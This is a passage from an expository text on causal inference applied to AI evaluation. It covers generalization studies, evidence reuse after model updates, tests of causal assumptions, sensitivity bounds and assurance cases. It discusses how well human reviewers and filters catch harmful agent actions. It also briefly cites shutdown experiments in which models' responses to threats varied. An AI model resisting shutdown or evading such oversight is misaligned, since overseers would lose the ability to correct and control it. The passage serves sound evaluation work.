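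Nastl and Hardt (2024) ran the most direct test in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*. They used 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several domains, such as different states or groups of people. For each task, they used prior research to classify the features by their causal relationship to the outcome. In the diabetes task, they classed education and former smoking as causal. Obesity was only "arguably causal", because diabetes treatment can also lead to weight gain. They classed high blood pressure as anti-causal, meaning that diabetes causes it.

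The main comparison included about 42,000 trained models. In all 16 tasks, models with every available feature were the most accurate in both old and new domains, within the margins of error. In 7 of the tasks, models with only the causal features often did little more than predict the most common answer. These models lost less accuracy in a new domain in only one task, where they mostly predicted the most common answer. Adding anti-causal features improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks that had them, the opposite of what the argument from invariance suggests.

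The result differed on one task, predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. Some smaller sets of features did better than the full set, but all of those sets left out the skill the question tested, which is plainly a cause of the answer.

The causal models did worse partly because they had so few features. For hospital mortality, Nastl and Hardt compared models using 5 causal features with models using all 7,491. Those 5 can't include every cause of death, so the guarantee never applied. Nastl and Hardt say their results are consistent with the theory but show that its assumptions rarely hold in data like these.

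### The replies

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) attribute this to hidden confounders that differ between domains. For example, a state's economic policies may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. The relation between the two then varies by state, and a non-causal feature can help by carrying information about the missing policies. Adding such features reduced the error in simulated data with a hidden confounder. The evidence that real data work this way is less direct. Several statistical relations differed between domains, but a change in the mechanism itself could also explain this, and the researchers asked GPT-4o to suggest what the hidden confounders might be.

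In their experiments, XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, had an average accuracy in new domains of 69.9% with only the causal features, 76.7% with the arguably causal ones added and 77.0% with all features. Nearly all of the loss from using only causal features therefore came from leaving out the arguably causal ones. Adding the features that are probably not causes made little difference.

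A different reply is that the tests were too easy. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most benchmarks contain no change that would lower a model's accuracy for relying on unstable correlations, so they can't show the benefit of avoiding such correlations. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for groups of cases on which models with higher accuracy in the old domain did worse in the new one. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set. A search for such groups will tend to find some, but groups this large suggest that average accuracy can hide a serious problem.

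*CAFE* (2026) used an approximate causal graph to guide the construction of new features. It reports that, under controlled changes, the resulting models lost only a quarter to a third as much performance as those built from correlations. This doesn't contradict Nastl and Hardt, who compared models using some of the existing features with models using all of them. The controlled changes also left the causal mechanisms intact by design, which favours a causal method.

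*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) concludes that causal knowledge is most useful when the change is large. That fits both the colour simulation and the 16 tasks. A developer who wants accurate predictions in a moderately different setting should therefore start with all the available features. Dropping a feature makes sense when there is a specific reason to expect its relation to the outcome to change. Asthma was such a feature in the pneumonia model, because it predicted survival only while asthmatic patients got intensive care.

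The 16 tasks concern predictions, so they don't refute the transport formula, but they are evidence against assuming by default that mechanisms are stable. Effects also vary between places. Nastl and Hardt cite evidence that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California.

### Reusing evidence after an update

A model update changes some mechanisms in a system and may leave others unchanged. Suppose an AI agent proposes actions and human reviewers approve or block them. In a trial with the old version, reviewers blocked 90% of obviously harmful actions and 30% of subtly harmful ones. Of the harmful actions the old version proposed, 80% were obvious and 20% were subtle, so reviewers blocked 78% of them overall (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%).

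The team runs the new version on its test tasks and finds that only 40% of the model's harmful proposals are obvious. If reviewers treat each kind of action as they did before, they will now block 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 30% = 54% of harmful proposals. The earlier figure of 78% no longer applies, but the team can reuse the 90% and 30% block rates without repeating the trial.

This is the transport formula again, with the kind of action in place of age. To justify using it, the team should show that reviewers have the same information, instructions and workload as before, and that the new actions resemble the old ones within each kind. The assumption fails if the new version explains its proposals more persuasively, or makes so many that reviewers start to rush.

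Evidence about the model's own behaviour is harder to reuse. In the shutdown experiments, the same change to the threat had a large effect on one model and almost none on another. Those models came from different developers. Two versions of one model may be more alike, but a team would have to check. Findings about a model's internals are especially fragile. Joshi and colleagues cite circuits that stopped explaining a behaviour when only the inputs changed, and an update can change the weights as well. Experiments on prompts are easy to rerun, so there is little reason to rely on old ones. Reuse saves the most when the evidence came from a long trial with people.

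A spot check can show that the reviewers' rates no longer hold. The team could slip 50 subtly harmful proposals from the new version into the reviewers' ordinary work, in a sandbox where none can take effect. At the old rate, reviewers would block about 15. If they blocked 5 or fewer, which would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 such checks, the team should stop using the old figure.

A check of this size is much worse at detecting moderate changes. If the true rate had fallen from 30% to 20%, a standard statistical test on 50 proposals would miss it more than half the time. Kostin and colleagues find a similar limit when developers use a few labelled cases from a new setting to choose between predictive models. In simple comparisons, detecting a gap half as large can take about four times as many cases.

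The team can run only a limited number of checks, so it should run them where a failure is both likely and serious. For the safeguard, that means long tasks in outside systems, which make up 63% of deployment. The team should also decide in advance which results would make it abandon the old evidence.

The check on reviewers should also include some of the old version's proposals. If reviewers now miss more of those too, something besides the proposals has changed since the trial, such as the reviewers' workload, and going back to the old model would not restore the 78%.

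## How can the assumptions be tested, and what remains when they fail?

A few dozen new cases can show that an old block rate no longer holds. Most causal assumptions are harder to check, and the available tests depend on the assumption.

Data can refute some of the assumptions. Positivity fails if no hard queries went to the small model, and a causal graph is wrong if it implies that two variables are unrelated when the data show a relation. An evaluator can ensure that other assumptions hold through the design of the study. For example, if a coin toss decides which model receives each query, the query's difficulty cannot influence the choice. But if nobody randomised, the claim that a log records every important confounder rests mainly on argument. Several checks can reveal errors in such an analysis, but an analysis that passes them all may still be wrong.

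### Overlap plots

An analyst can check positivity with an overlap plot. The analyst uses each case's recorded features to estimate its probability of receiving the treatment, then draws one histogram of these probabilities for the treated cases and another for the untreated cases. If the router sent nearly all legal queries to the large model, the large model's histogram will have a peak near 1, where the small model's is almost empty.

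The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes a tension between the assumptions of no hidden confounders and overlap. Recording more features makes a hidden confounder less likely, but it also makes the treatment more predictable, which reduces overlap. Logs from language models are an extreme case, because the full prompt may reveal exactly why the router chose a model. Analysts often drop cases with extreme treatment probabilities, but the result then no longer covers the kinds of cases they dropped, such as legal queries.

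A plot that shows good overlap can also be misleading. If the analyst estimates the probabilities from query length alone, the histograms may overlap almost perfectly even though the small model never received a legal query. Good overlap also does not show that the two groups are alike in characteristics the log does not record.

### Independences that a graph implies

Suppose the router avoids the large model at busy times. Its causal graph has an arrow from time of day to the choice of model, but none from time of day to success. If the graph is right, success should be unrelated to time of day among queries of equal difficulty that went to the same model.

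If the large model solves 60% of hard queries at night but only 50% at noon, the graph is wrong. The model may be timing out under load, which would require another arrow. Or the router may send only the hardest of these queries to the large model at noon, which would make the variation in difficulty among queries labeled "hard" a confounder.

Many wrong graphs would pass the same test. The three graphs of temperature, ice and hard landings all imply the same pattern, and a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independences, so no independence test can reject it. A test on a small log can also miss a real dependence. Testing many independences makes it more likely that a correct graph will fail at least one test. If the graph implies 20 independences and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, this will happen about 64% of the time, assuming the tests are independent.

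Comparing logs from several sites can sometimes show that the assumption of no hidden confounder is false. *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025) tests whether the way treatment depends on recorded features changes from site to site in step with the way outcomes depend on them. A hidden confounder can make these relationships change together because it affects both treatment and outcomes. The method assumes that the two relationships would otherwise vary independently, and it could miss a confounder that works the same way at every site.

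### Placebo treatments

One common check replaces the real treatment with a fake one that cannot have had an effect. In a study of energy-efficiency measures, *Who cuts emissions, who turns up the heat?* (2025) shuffled the treatment labels 1,600 times and estimated the effect each time. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025) did this 10,000 times in a study of messages that encourage people to save water and energy. The average effects in this second study were −0.0001 and −0.0032, which it took as support for its assumptions.

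Shuffling the treatment labels can't reveal confounding, because it breaks the link between the treatment and everything else, including the confounders. In the invented router log, shuffling would give each model about the same share of hard queries and a success rate near 73.5%, so even the raw comparison, which is wrong by 25.5 points, would pass the test. The test is useful for catching programming errors and estimators that find effects in noise.

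A better placebo test keeps the process that selected who got the treatment. Coston (2026) explains in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* that researchers who study a new law often check for an "effect" before it came into force. Suppose some hospital wards choose to adopt an AI tool in March. If their letters already had fewer errors than other wards' letters in February, the tool did not cause that difference. Finding no difference in February would be encouraging, but it would not rule out other changes in March, such as staff retraining.

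### Negative-control outcomes

A negative-control outcome has the same confounders as the outcome of interest, but the treatment cannot affect it. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* gives an example from a study of COVID-19 vaccines in US veterans. Vaccines are thought to have no effect on infections in the first ten days after vaccination, so a method that finds an effect in that period must be biased, perhaps because vaccinated people are more cautious.

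Suppose doctors can choose to use a tool that checks discharge letters for missing medications. Of the letters written by doctors who use it, 1% omit a medication, compared with 3% of other doctors' letters. The tool doesn't check appointment dates, but its users also get fewer of them wrong, 2% compared with 4%. Careful doctors may be more likely to use the tool, in which case their carefulness explains some or all of the difference in omissions.

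Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, warn that the bias in the control can differ in size and even direction from the bias in the main result. Subtracting the 2-point gap in wrong dates (the control) from the 2-point gap in omissions therefore wouldn't show that the tool does nothing. The tool might also affect dates indirectly, by giving doctors more time to check them.

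Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, note that the assumption of shared biases cannot be tested. If the two groups had got the same number of dates wrong, the reason could have been too few letters, two biases that cancelled out, or that the confounder affects medications but not dates. Of 184 papers in a review that Bots and colleagues cite, only 4.3% explained why the control should share the biases of the main comparison, and 43.5% did not specify which bias the control was meant to detect.

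Coston applies the same logic to predictive algorithms. A university may want to predict how well applicants would do but worry that its model mainly predicts their race or gender. Coston's test recalibrates the model's scores for each outcome and compares the prediction errors. To pass, the model must predict acceptable outcomes, such as later grades, better than it predicts an unacceptable one, such as race. In an admissions example, the model passed for gender but not for race.

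The failure for race is inconclusive because the test can miss a real difference. The pass for gender does not rule out bias, since a model can predict grades better than it predicts gender and still give women lower scores than equally qualified men.

### Planted effects and LIBERTy

Another check is to create data with a known effect and see whether the method recovers it. The simulated routing logs and model rankings described earlier worked this way. Passing shows that the method works when the data resemble the simulation. A simulation without a hidden confounder can't show how well the method would work if the real log had one.

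In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built such a test for explanations of language models. These explanations estimate how much a concept, such as an applicant's work experience, affects a model's prediction. To check them, researchers need to know how the prediction would change if the concept were different.

Toker and colleagues wrote a structural causal model for each of three tasks: screening CVs, detecting diseases from patients' descriptions, and predicting violence against nurses from interviews. Each model has at least eight concepts. GPT-4o turned the concept values into text, using a template and a persona to make the texts varied and realistic.

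To create a counterfactual, the researchers kept the background noise, template and persona fixed, changed one concept, and recomputed the concepts that depend on it. Changing an applicant's gender could therefore also change their education and experience. GPT-4o then wrote a new text with its randomness switched off. The difference between a model's predictions for the original and new texts is the correct answer for that pair. The three test sets contain 3,247 pairs in total.

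The researchers tested eight explanation methods on five models. Seven can explain individual predictions, and the eighth only ranks concepts by overall importance. In the table, an error of 0 is perfect. The last column shows how often a method correctly identified which of two changes had the larger effect on a prediction, where 1 is perfect.

| How the method estimates the effect of a change | Error | Correct order |
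|---|---|---|
| Finds a similar text with the changed concept, using a network fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Finds a text with similar predicted concepts (two versions) | 0.44–0.45 | 0.69 |
| Finds a similar text using a general-purpose network (two versions) | 0.49–0.51 | 0.64–0.65 |
| Asks a language model to rewrite the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erases the concept from the model's activations (disease task only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

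Even the best method made large errors, and its accuracy depended on the model. Its error was 0.16 for DeBERTa-v3, a small model fine-tuned on the task, but 0.48 for GPT-4o. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume an explanation method that works on a small model will also work on a large one.

Rewriting had beaten matching on CEBaB, an older benchmark in which people wrote the counterfactual texts. Toker and colleagues suggest that people and language models both edit as little as possible, so CEBaB favoured rewrites that resembled human edits. But LIBERTy may favour matching, because the matched texts came from the same generator as the test texts. An auditor may not have a similar collection of texts to match against.

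The benchmark's texts are synthetic and its causal graphs simplify reality. Toker and colleagues reply that the graphs need not describe the world correctly, because the benchmark measures effects on a model's predictions. That is reasonable for comparing explanation methods, but the errors could differ on text that people wrote.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

When the checks can't rule out a hidden confounder, sensitivity analysis can show how strong it would have to be to overturn the result. Suppose that, after adjustment for everything in the log, an agent's tasks fail 20% of the time without human review and 10% with it, a risk ratio of 2. Unlogged differences in urgency could explain the gap if urgent tasks fail more often and get less review.

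Let a be the factor by which urgency raises the risk of failure, and b the factor by which urgent tasks are more common among those without review. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, use the result that such a confounder can change the risk ratio by a factor of at most

B = ab / (a + b − 1)

To find the weakest confounder that could explain the whole result, with both factors equal, set a = b = E and B = RR. This gives E² − 2RR × E + RR = 0, and the relevant solution is the E-value:

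E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

For a risk ratio of 2, the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. To explain away the whole association, urgency would have to multiply the risk of failure by 3.4 and be 3.4 times as common among tasks without review, after adjustment for the recorded variables. If one factor is smaller, the other must be larger. For example, 2.5 and 6 would also be enough.

The same formula applies to the end of the confidence interval closest to 1. If the interval ran from 1.3 to 3.1, a confounder with both factors at 1.9 could make the data compatible with no effect.

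E-values and p-values measure different things, so a more statistically significant association can have a lower E-value. VanderWeele and Ding compare two studies of breastfeeding. The association with childhood leukaemia had a p-value below 0.001 and an E-value of 1.8, while the association with the mother's risk of ovarian cancer had a p-value of 0.006 and an E-value of 3.4. Chance is a less likely explanation for the leukaemia result, but weaker confounding could explain it.

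Critics object that the E-value merely re-expresses the risk ratio and contains no information about which confounders exist or how strong they are. In the router log, the E-value might falsely reassure an analyst who had no data on query difficulty. The large model failed on 33% of its queries and the small one on 20%, which gives a risk ratio of 1.65 and an E-value of 2.7. But hard queries were four times as common among the large model's queries as among the small model's, and the large model failed on hard queries eight times as often as on easy ones. Confounding by difficulty was strong enough to reverse the result.

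VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, agree that an E-value needs context and set no cutoff for what counts as large. They say that even a large E-value provides little evidence if several important confounders are missing from the data. They recommend naming the likely confounders and comparing the E-value with the strength of measured ones. *Real Effect or Bias?* (2023) likewise recommends using the strongest measured confounder as a benchmark. Using difficulty as the benchmark would have lowered confidence in the router result, but only if someone had recorded difficulty.

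Analysts who match similar treated and untreated cases can use the statistician Paul Rosenbaum's measure, an assumed limit on how much a hidden variable could change the odds that one member of a pair, rather than the other, received the treatment. *A First Course in Causal Inference* applies it to a well-known dataset on job training. Assuming no hidden confounding, the p-value is 0.002. If a hidden variable could change the odds by a factor of just over 1.23, the result might no longer be significant at the 5% level.

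### Bounds without assumptions about confounding

Even if no one can defend a limit on confounding, the data still rule out some answers. Suppose 60% of an agent's tasks had a safeguard and 90% of those succeeded, which is 54% of all tasks. Nobody knows how the other 40% would have gone with the safeguard. The success rate with the safeguard on every task could therefore be anywhere from 54%, if all of those other tasks would have failed, to 94%, if all would have succeeded.

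These bounds, which the economist Charles Manski helped to develop, allow for any amount of confounding. They would refute a vendor's claim that the safeguard could raise success to 97% on these tasks. More data of the same kind would not narrow them, because their width comes from the 40% of tasks that ran without the safeguard.

The bounds on an effect are wider. Suppose 70% of the tasks without the safeguard succeeded, which is 28% of all tasks. By the same reasoning, the success rate if no task had the safeguard lies between 28% and 88%. The safeguard's effect could be anywhere from 54 − 88 = −34 points to 94 − 28 = +66 points. For a yes-or-no outcome, this range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero, so the bounds alone can never show that a treatment works.

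One credible assumption can narrow the range considerably. If engineers can show that the safeguard never causes a task to fail, then every task that succeeded without it would also have succeeded with it. The success rate if every task had the safeguard must then be at least 54% + 28% = 82%, so it lies between 82% and 94%.

Bounds are also useful when positivity fails for only a few cases. Suppose the small model never received the 5% of queries that were legal, and its estimated success rate on the rest, after adjustment, is 70%. Its overall success rate is then between 66.5%, if it would fail every legal query, and 71.5%, if it would succeed on all of them. An evaluator can report that range instead of inventing a figure for legal queries or leaving them out.

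### Faithfulness and causal discovery

Algorithms that learn a causal graph from data usually assume faithfulness, which means that when two variables are unrelated in the data, they are unrelated because of the graph's structure and not because effects happen to cancel out.

Suppose a safeguard raises an agent's success rate by 6 points by preventing harmful commands, but lowers it by 6 points by slowing the agent down. The safeguard and success are then uncorrelated, so a discovery algorithm may conclude that neither affects the other. The opposing effects in the résumé-scoring study would pose the same problem.

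The two effects are unlikely to cancel exactly, but near-cancellation is enough to make an algorithm err when it works from a finite sample. If the effects were +6 and −5 points, an estimate from a log with 1,000 tasks in each group would have a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so the algorithm would usually miss the net effect of 1 point.

Cancellation can also be deliberate. If a company adds servers whenever traffic rises, response times may stay constant, so traffic looks unrelated to response time even though it slows the system. A team that adjusts a content filter to hold the refusal rate steady creates the same pattern. Deployed AI systems often have such controls, so it is risky to assume faithfulness when analyzing their logs.

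The evidence from real data is not encouraging. In 2018 Xun Zheng and colleagues tested two discovery algorithms on measurements of 11 proteins and related molecules in human immune cells, for which biologists have an accepted graph with 20 arrows. They counted how many arrows someone would have to add, delete or reverse to correct each algorithm's graph. Both graphs needed 22 corrections, while a graph with no arrows would have needed 20. The accepted graph may contain mistakes, but the algorithms did not recover it.

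Discovery methods often do much better on simulated data than on real data, but Alexander Reisach and colleagues showed in 2021 that this can be an artefact. In many simulations, variables further down the causal chain vary more, so an algorithm can guess the causal order from how much each variable varies. This advantage disappears when researchers put all the variables on the same scale.

The data may also leave some arrows undecided, as in the drone example. In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three discovery algorithms to the Adult census data. One algorithm left the direction of two arrows open, including the one between gender and occupation, so up to four graphs fit the data equally well.

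Monjezi and colleagues then generated data from two of these graphs and trained classifiers with various features left out. Dropping features always narrowed the gap between men and women with one graph, but with the other it narrowed the gap in some cases and widened it in others. A developer could therefore draw different lessons about fairness from graphs that cannot be distinguished using the original data. Most people would reject an arrow from occupation to gender, but they would be relying on background knowledge rather than the data.

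### When one case affects another

Randomisation does not prevent interference between cases, which is common when AI agents share a memory or users share a platform.

Suppose a company randomly assigns a safeguard to half of its agents' tasks, and the safeguard also writes warnings into a memory that all the agents read. Tasks with the safeguard fail 12% of the time and those without it 20%, so the trial shows a benefit of 8 percentage points. But the warnings helped both groups. With no safeguard anywhere, 30% of tasks would have failed, and with the safeguard everywhere, 10% would have, so the benefit of a full launch is 20 points.

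Interference can also make a useless system look good. Suppose an online marketplace gives a random half of its sellers an AI assistant that writes better listings. Those sellers each make 12 sales a week and the others make 8, but only because buyers switch from one group to the other. If every seller had the assistant, each would make 10 sales, the same as if none did.

In both trials the two groups were comparable at the start, but the treatment changed the comparison group's outcomes.

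A better design randomises groups that don't affect each other. The company could give each team of agents its own memory and randomise teams, and the marketplace could randomise regions if buyers rarely shop across them. Where everyone shares one system, evaluators can switch the treatment on and off for randomly chosen periods, but a warning left in memory would carry over into the next period unless someone deletes it. These designs give less precise estimates, as trials do when they randomise doctors instead of patients.

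Evaluators can measure interference by varying the share of tasks that are treated. They might apply the safeguard to none of the tasks in some teams, half in others and all in the rest. If untreated tasks fail less often in the half-treated teams than in the untreated teams, the safeguard is affecting tasks that don't have it. If the company has already run a trial that randomised single tasks, it can still report how treated and untreated tasks compared when half had the safeguard, but it should not present that difference as the effect of a full launch.

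## When does an assurance case need causal evidence?

A causal estimate usually reaches a regulator or buyer as part of an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to evidence through stated reasoning and assumptions. Engineers call an assurance case about safety a safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the parts with a hypothetical developer that claims it could detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI system offline within seven days.

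This claim breaks down into smaller ones, including that monitoring detects the attack within a day and that the company can shut the system down within a day. The evidence for the shutdown claim is a successful test of the emergency procedure. Side-claims cover what else must be true for the reasoning to work. Here, each step must follow the last without delay, and the test must resemble a real emergency.

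A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. It can contradict a claim directly, as when an attack goes unnoticed for months. It can cast doubt on the evidence, for example if nobody recorded the test properly. Or it can break the link between the evidence and the claim, for example if the test went well but executives might still hesitate to shut down a profitable system. If nobody can refute a serious defeater, the claim it applies to loses its support, and so does every claim that depends on that one.

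### Where causal claims enter

In the discharge-letter example, the claim that a model omits a medication in 2% of letters needs a representative sample and accurate counting. Suppose the hospital then adds a second model to check each draft, and omissions fall. An assurance case that attributes the fall to the checker may contain three causal claims: the first model omitted medications because it overlooked those that appeared late in long records, the checker prevents these omissions, and nothing else explains the fall.

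These claims can be true or false separately. The checker may work even if the diagnosis is wrong, because it catches omissions of every kind. It may also be useless even if the diagnosis is right, because the second model overlooks the same late entries. Both models may be irrelevant if the hospital introduced a better record system in the same month. The hospital has to defend the diagnosis only if its argument relies on that diagnosis, for example to predict that shorter records would also help.

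### Common support and fairness

*AI assurance using causal inference* (Svetovidov, Rahman and Batarseh, 2021) is an early attempt to connect the two fields. It proposes drawing a causal graph of the data to help choose a model's inputs and outputs. It also suggests that common support, also called positivity, can "by itself" address fairness and ethics.

Svetovidov and colleagues describe common support as a lack of bias in treatment decisions, but their formula only requires treatment probabilities above zero. Their description confuses a condition for measuring an effect with a standard for making decisions. Suppose a follow-up call from a nurse lowers a patient's risk of readmission from 20% to 10%. A hospital has two groups of 1,000 equally ill patients, and it calls a random 90% of one group and 10% of the other. Common support holds, and the hospital can estimate the effect correctly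 in both groups, but the first group has 900 × 10% + 100 × 20% = 110 readmissions, while the second has 190.

A policy can also be fair without common support. A hospital that calls every patient above a certain risk score and nobody below it violates the condition, but may still treat the two groups alike. Common support still helps a fairness auditor estimate the effect of a call, which the auditor needs to work out how many readmissions an unequal policy causes.

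In the chapter's experiment, Svetovidov and colleagues estimated that passing a technology law raised the number of internet users in a US state by 828,406. Randomly assigned placebo laws gave an effect of only 2,876, and they concluded that the model was consistent, while cautioning that the figure was not exact. But the estimated increase is larger than the total number of internet users in Alaska, which was about 550,000. One possible explanation is that populous states have more users and pass more laws, since the listed covariates include population density but not population. The placebo check, like the shuffled placebo tests described earlier, could not reveal such confounding. The estimate also concerns the effect of laws, not how an AI system behaves.

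### From training data to failure

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) applies causal reasoning to the system itself. In Burton's account, a gap in the training data leaves a weakness in the trained model. When an input exposes that weakness, the model makes an error, which becomes a failure if no later check catches it. For a car that detects pedestrians, the gap might be a shortage of images of wheelchair users, and the later check might compare the model's output with a second sensor's.

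Burton describes four categories of evidence: measured failure rates, tests for particular weaknesses, the performance of safeguards during operation, and improvements to the design, such as a more balanced training set. Failure rates alone are rarely enough because nobody knows exactly how often a car will meet each dangerous situation, and lower target rates require more precise estimates. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million encounters, a company would need about three million representative encounters without a failure.

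Splitting a failure into steps makes it easier to test, but the steps can share a cause. Suppose a camera misses 1 in 1,000 pedestrians, and in clear weather a laser sensor catches 90% of those misses. Multiplying the two miss rates suggests that the car misses 1 in 10,000. But if 60% of the camera's misses happen in fog, where the laser catches only half, the laser catches 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50% = 66% overall, and the car misses 3.4 in 10,000. An assurance case that multiplies these rates therefore needs a side-claim that the sensors do not tend to fail together.

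Burton's pedestrian example lists plausible causes and countermeasures but does not measure how much each countermeasure helps. To show that a more balanced training set reduces missed pedestrians, a developer would have to train models with and without the balancing, as in the training-data experiments described earlier.

### Ruling out rival explanations

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes a template for a "root-cause argument". The developer describes the observed failures, lists competing explanations, and says which tests distinguished between them. The developer then claims that a mitigation is in place and removes the hazard.

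Lee and colleagues' example is weaker than the template. In it, an AI system for managing risk kept crashing after long use, and its engineers suspected a memory leak, corrupted user data or overheating. When they updated the memory software, the crashes stopped, so they concluded that a leak was the cause. But installing the update may have restarted the system, and the workload or temperature could have changed at the same time. Running the old and new software side by side on the same data and hardware would be much more convincing. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such reasoning depends on expert judgement and is prone to confirmation bias.

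They classed only 13 of the 112 studies they reviewed as explicitly making a causal or explanatory argument. Their own case study does not make one. It covers a government pilot in which GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who score each tender. Nobody knows the correct scores, so the claim was that scoring by a person and an AI is no worse than scoring by two people. On 200 synthetic tenders, the inconsistency rate was 2.8% for a person paired with the AI and 3.0% for two people.

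Because both pairs scored the same tenders, this comparison does support a limited causal claim about how the replacement affected consistency. But the difference of 0.2 points amounts to less than one tender in 200, so it is not evidence of an improvement. Consistency is also different from accuracy, since a person and an AI might agree because both favour well-written bids. To support their conclusion that the process can be safely adopted, Lee and colleagues would need evidence that the decisions are sound and that the synthetic tenders resemble real ones.

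### A worked argument

The hospital could write its argument about the checker as follows.

**Claim.** On adult wards, the checker (M) reduces the omission of current medications (F) from signed discharge letters (U).

**Estimand.** With Y = 1 for a signed letter that omits a medication, the quantity is

P(Y = 1 | do(no doctor has the checker)) − P(Y = 1 | do(every doctor has the checker))

averaged over the letters that adult wards will write in the coming year.

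In an experiment, the hospital randomly gives the checker to 60 of 120 doctors, and each doctor signs 100 letters. Pharmacists who don't know which doctors have it compare every letter with the patient's medication record. They find omissions in 120 of 6,000 letters without the checker (2%) and 66 of 6,000 with it (1.1%). If the correlation between letters by the same doctor is 0.01, the difference of 0.9 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 1.5.

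The claim is about signed letters, so the hospital could not have supported it by testing the checker on stored drafts alone, though that would have been much cheaper. Doctors may ignore the checker's warnings, or read less carefully because they expect it to find mistakes.

The table lists the side-claims and how a reviewer might attack them.

| Side-claim | Possible defeater | Possible answer |
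|---|---|---|
| The two groups differ only by chance and the checker | Doctors who disliked the checker left the trial | Keep every letter in its assigned group and report missing letters |
| Doctors without the checker worked as usual | They heard about its warnings and became more careful | Repeat the trial with whole wards |
| Pharmacists can recognise an omission | The medication record is itself incomplete | Ask a sample of patients what they take |
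| The hospital will use the software it tested | The provider has replaced the drafting model | Log versions and retest after a change |
| Future letters resemble those in the trial | The trial left out weekends, when staff are busier | Extend the trial to weekends |
| The checker does no comparable harm | It adds drugs that patients have stopped taking | Count wrong additions as well as omissions |

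The last side-claim matters only if the hospital also claims that the checker makes letters safer, because a letter can list every current drug and still be dangerous.

Defeaters also differ in how much they weaken a claim. If doctors without the checker became more careful, the trial understated its benefit, and the claim that it reduces omissions still holds. Incomplete records are a bigger problem because they can hide omissions. Suppose another 1% of letters in each group omit a drug that is also missing from the record. The true rates are then 3% and 2.1%. The difference is still 0.9 points, but the checker removes 30% of omissions rather than 45%.

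A reviewer should also challenge the wording. The trial supports "reduces", but its interval is too wide to support "halves". It also provides no direct evidence about children's wards, where a vendor might be tempted to quote it.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends building a countercase, an argument for the opposite of the main claim. In this example, the countercase might be that the checker makes letters more dangerous by adding old drugs and making doctors complacent. Someone arguing this will ask for the number of wrong additions, which the checker's supporters may not have thought to collect. Barrett and colleagues also recommend outside challengers, because developers have a motive to find their own systems safe. They cite an external review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of inadvertent launch.

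Small doubts about each side-claim add up. If the hospital were 95% confident in each of the six, and they were independent and all necessary, it would be about 74% confident (0.95⁶) that all six hold. Barrett and colleagues calculated that an argument with seven such parts needs 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall. In interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of quantifying confidence, and only one had a positive view. The calculation is more useful for finding the weakest part of a case than for deciding whether to release a system.

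**Monitoring.** After release every doctor has the checker, so the hospital no longer has a comparison group. Pharmacists could still examine 500 signed letters a month, in which they should find five or six omissions. If the hospital investigates whenever they find 12 or more, it will have a false alarm in about 1% of months. But if the rate returned to 2%, it would investigate in only about 30% of months, giving it roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting the increase within four months.

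The alarm would not show why the rate had risen. To find out, the hospital could delete medications from some stored drafts and see whether the checker still flags those drafts. If it does, the cause probably lies in the new drafts or in how doctors respond to warnings.

### When correlational evidence is enough

A hospital can often avoid the need for causal evidence by making a narrower claim. If its policy allows omissions in up to 1.5% of letters, it can count the letters with omissions in a representative sample of finished letters. It doesn't have to know whether the checker, the drafting model or the doctors kept the rate low. The estimate applies as long as the software, staff and patients stay much the same. But a manager deciding whether to keep paying for the checker needs to know its causal effect, which requires a comparison with letters written without it.

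Correlational evidence can also show that a failure is possible. One letter that omits a patient's insulin refutes the claim that the system never omits a medication, whatever caused the omission. A test without failures doesn't prove that claim, since the test may have been too small or too easy.

Predictive evidence is enough for an alarm. If letters based on long records contain more omissions, the hospital can send them to a pharmacist to check without knowing why the omissions occur. But the claim that this check reduces omissions is causal, and it could be false if the pharmacists are under time pressure.

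### The cost of causal work

At five minutes a letter, pharmacists would need 1,000 hours to check the 12,000 letters in the hospital's trial. To estimate the 2% omission rate to within 0.9 points, they would need to check 1,000 letters, which would take about 83 hours. The trial also takes longer to complete.

Access limits what each party can test. A buyer can randomise which of its own staff use a product, but it usually can't retrain the model or edit its activations. The developer can change the model in these ways but doesn't control the buyer's staff or patients. An assurance case about outcomes in use may therefore need evidence from both parties.

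Causal expertise is also scarce. In *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML*, Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2025) favour wider use of causal methods but concede that causal knowledge is often unavailable, that experts' causal graphs can be subjective, and that causal structures in large models are difficult to validate. They consider auditing one of the less demanding uses because it does not change the training process.

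The effort of gathering causal evidence is easiest to justify when an assurance case relies on a safeguard to prevent serious harm. If a company plans to let an agent run without human review because a filter blocks dangerous commands, it needs to know what the filter prevents on its own. The company can't learn this from a low incident rate recorded while both the filter and human review were in place.

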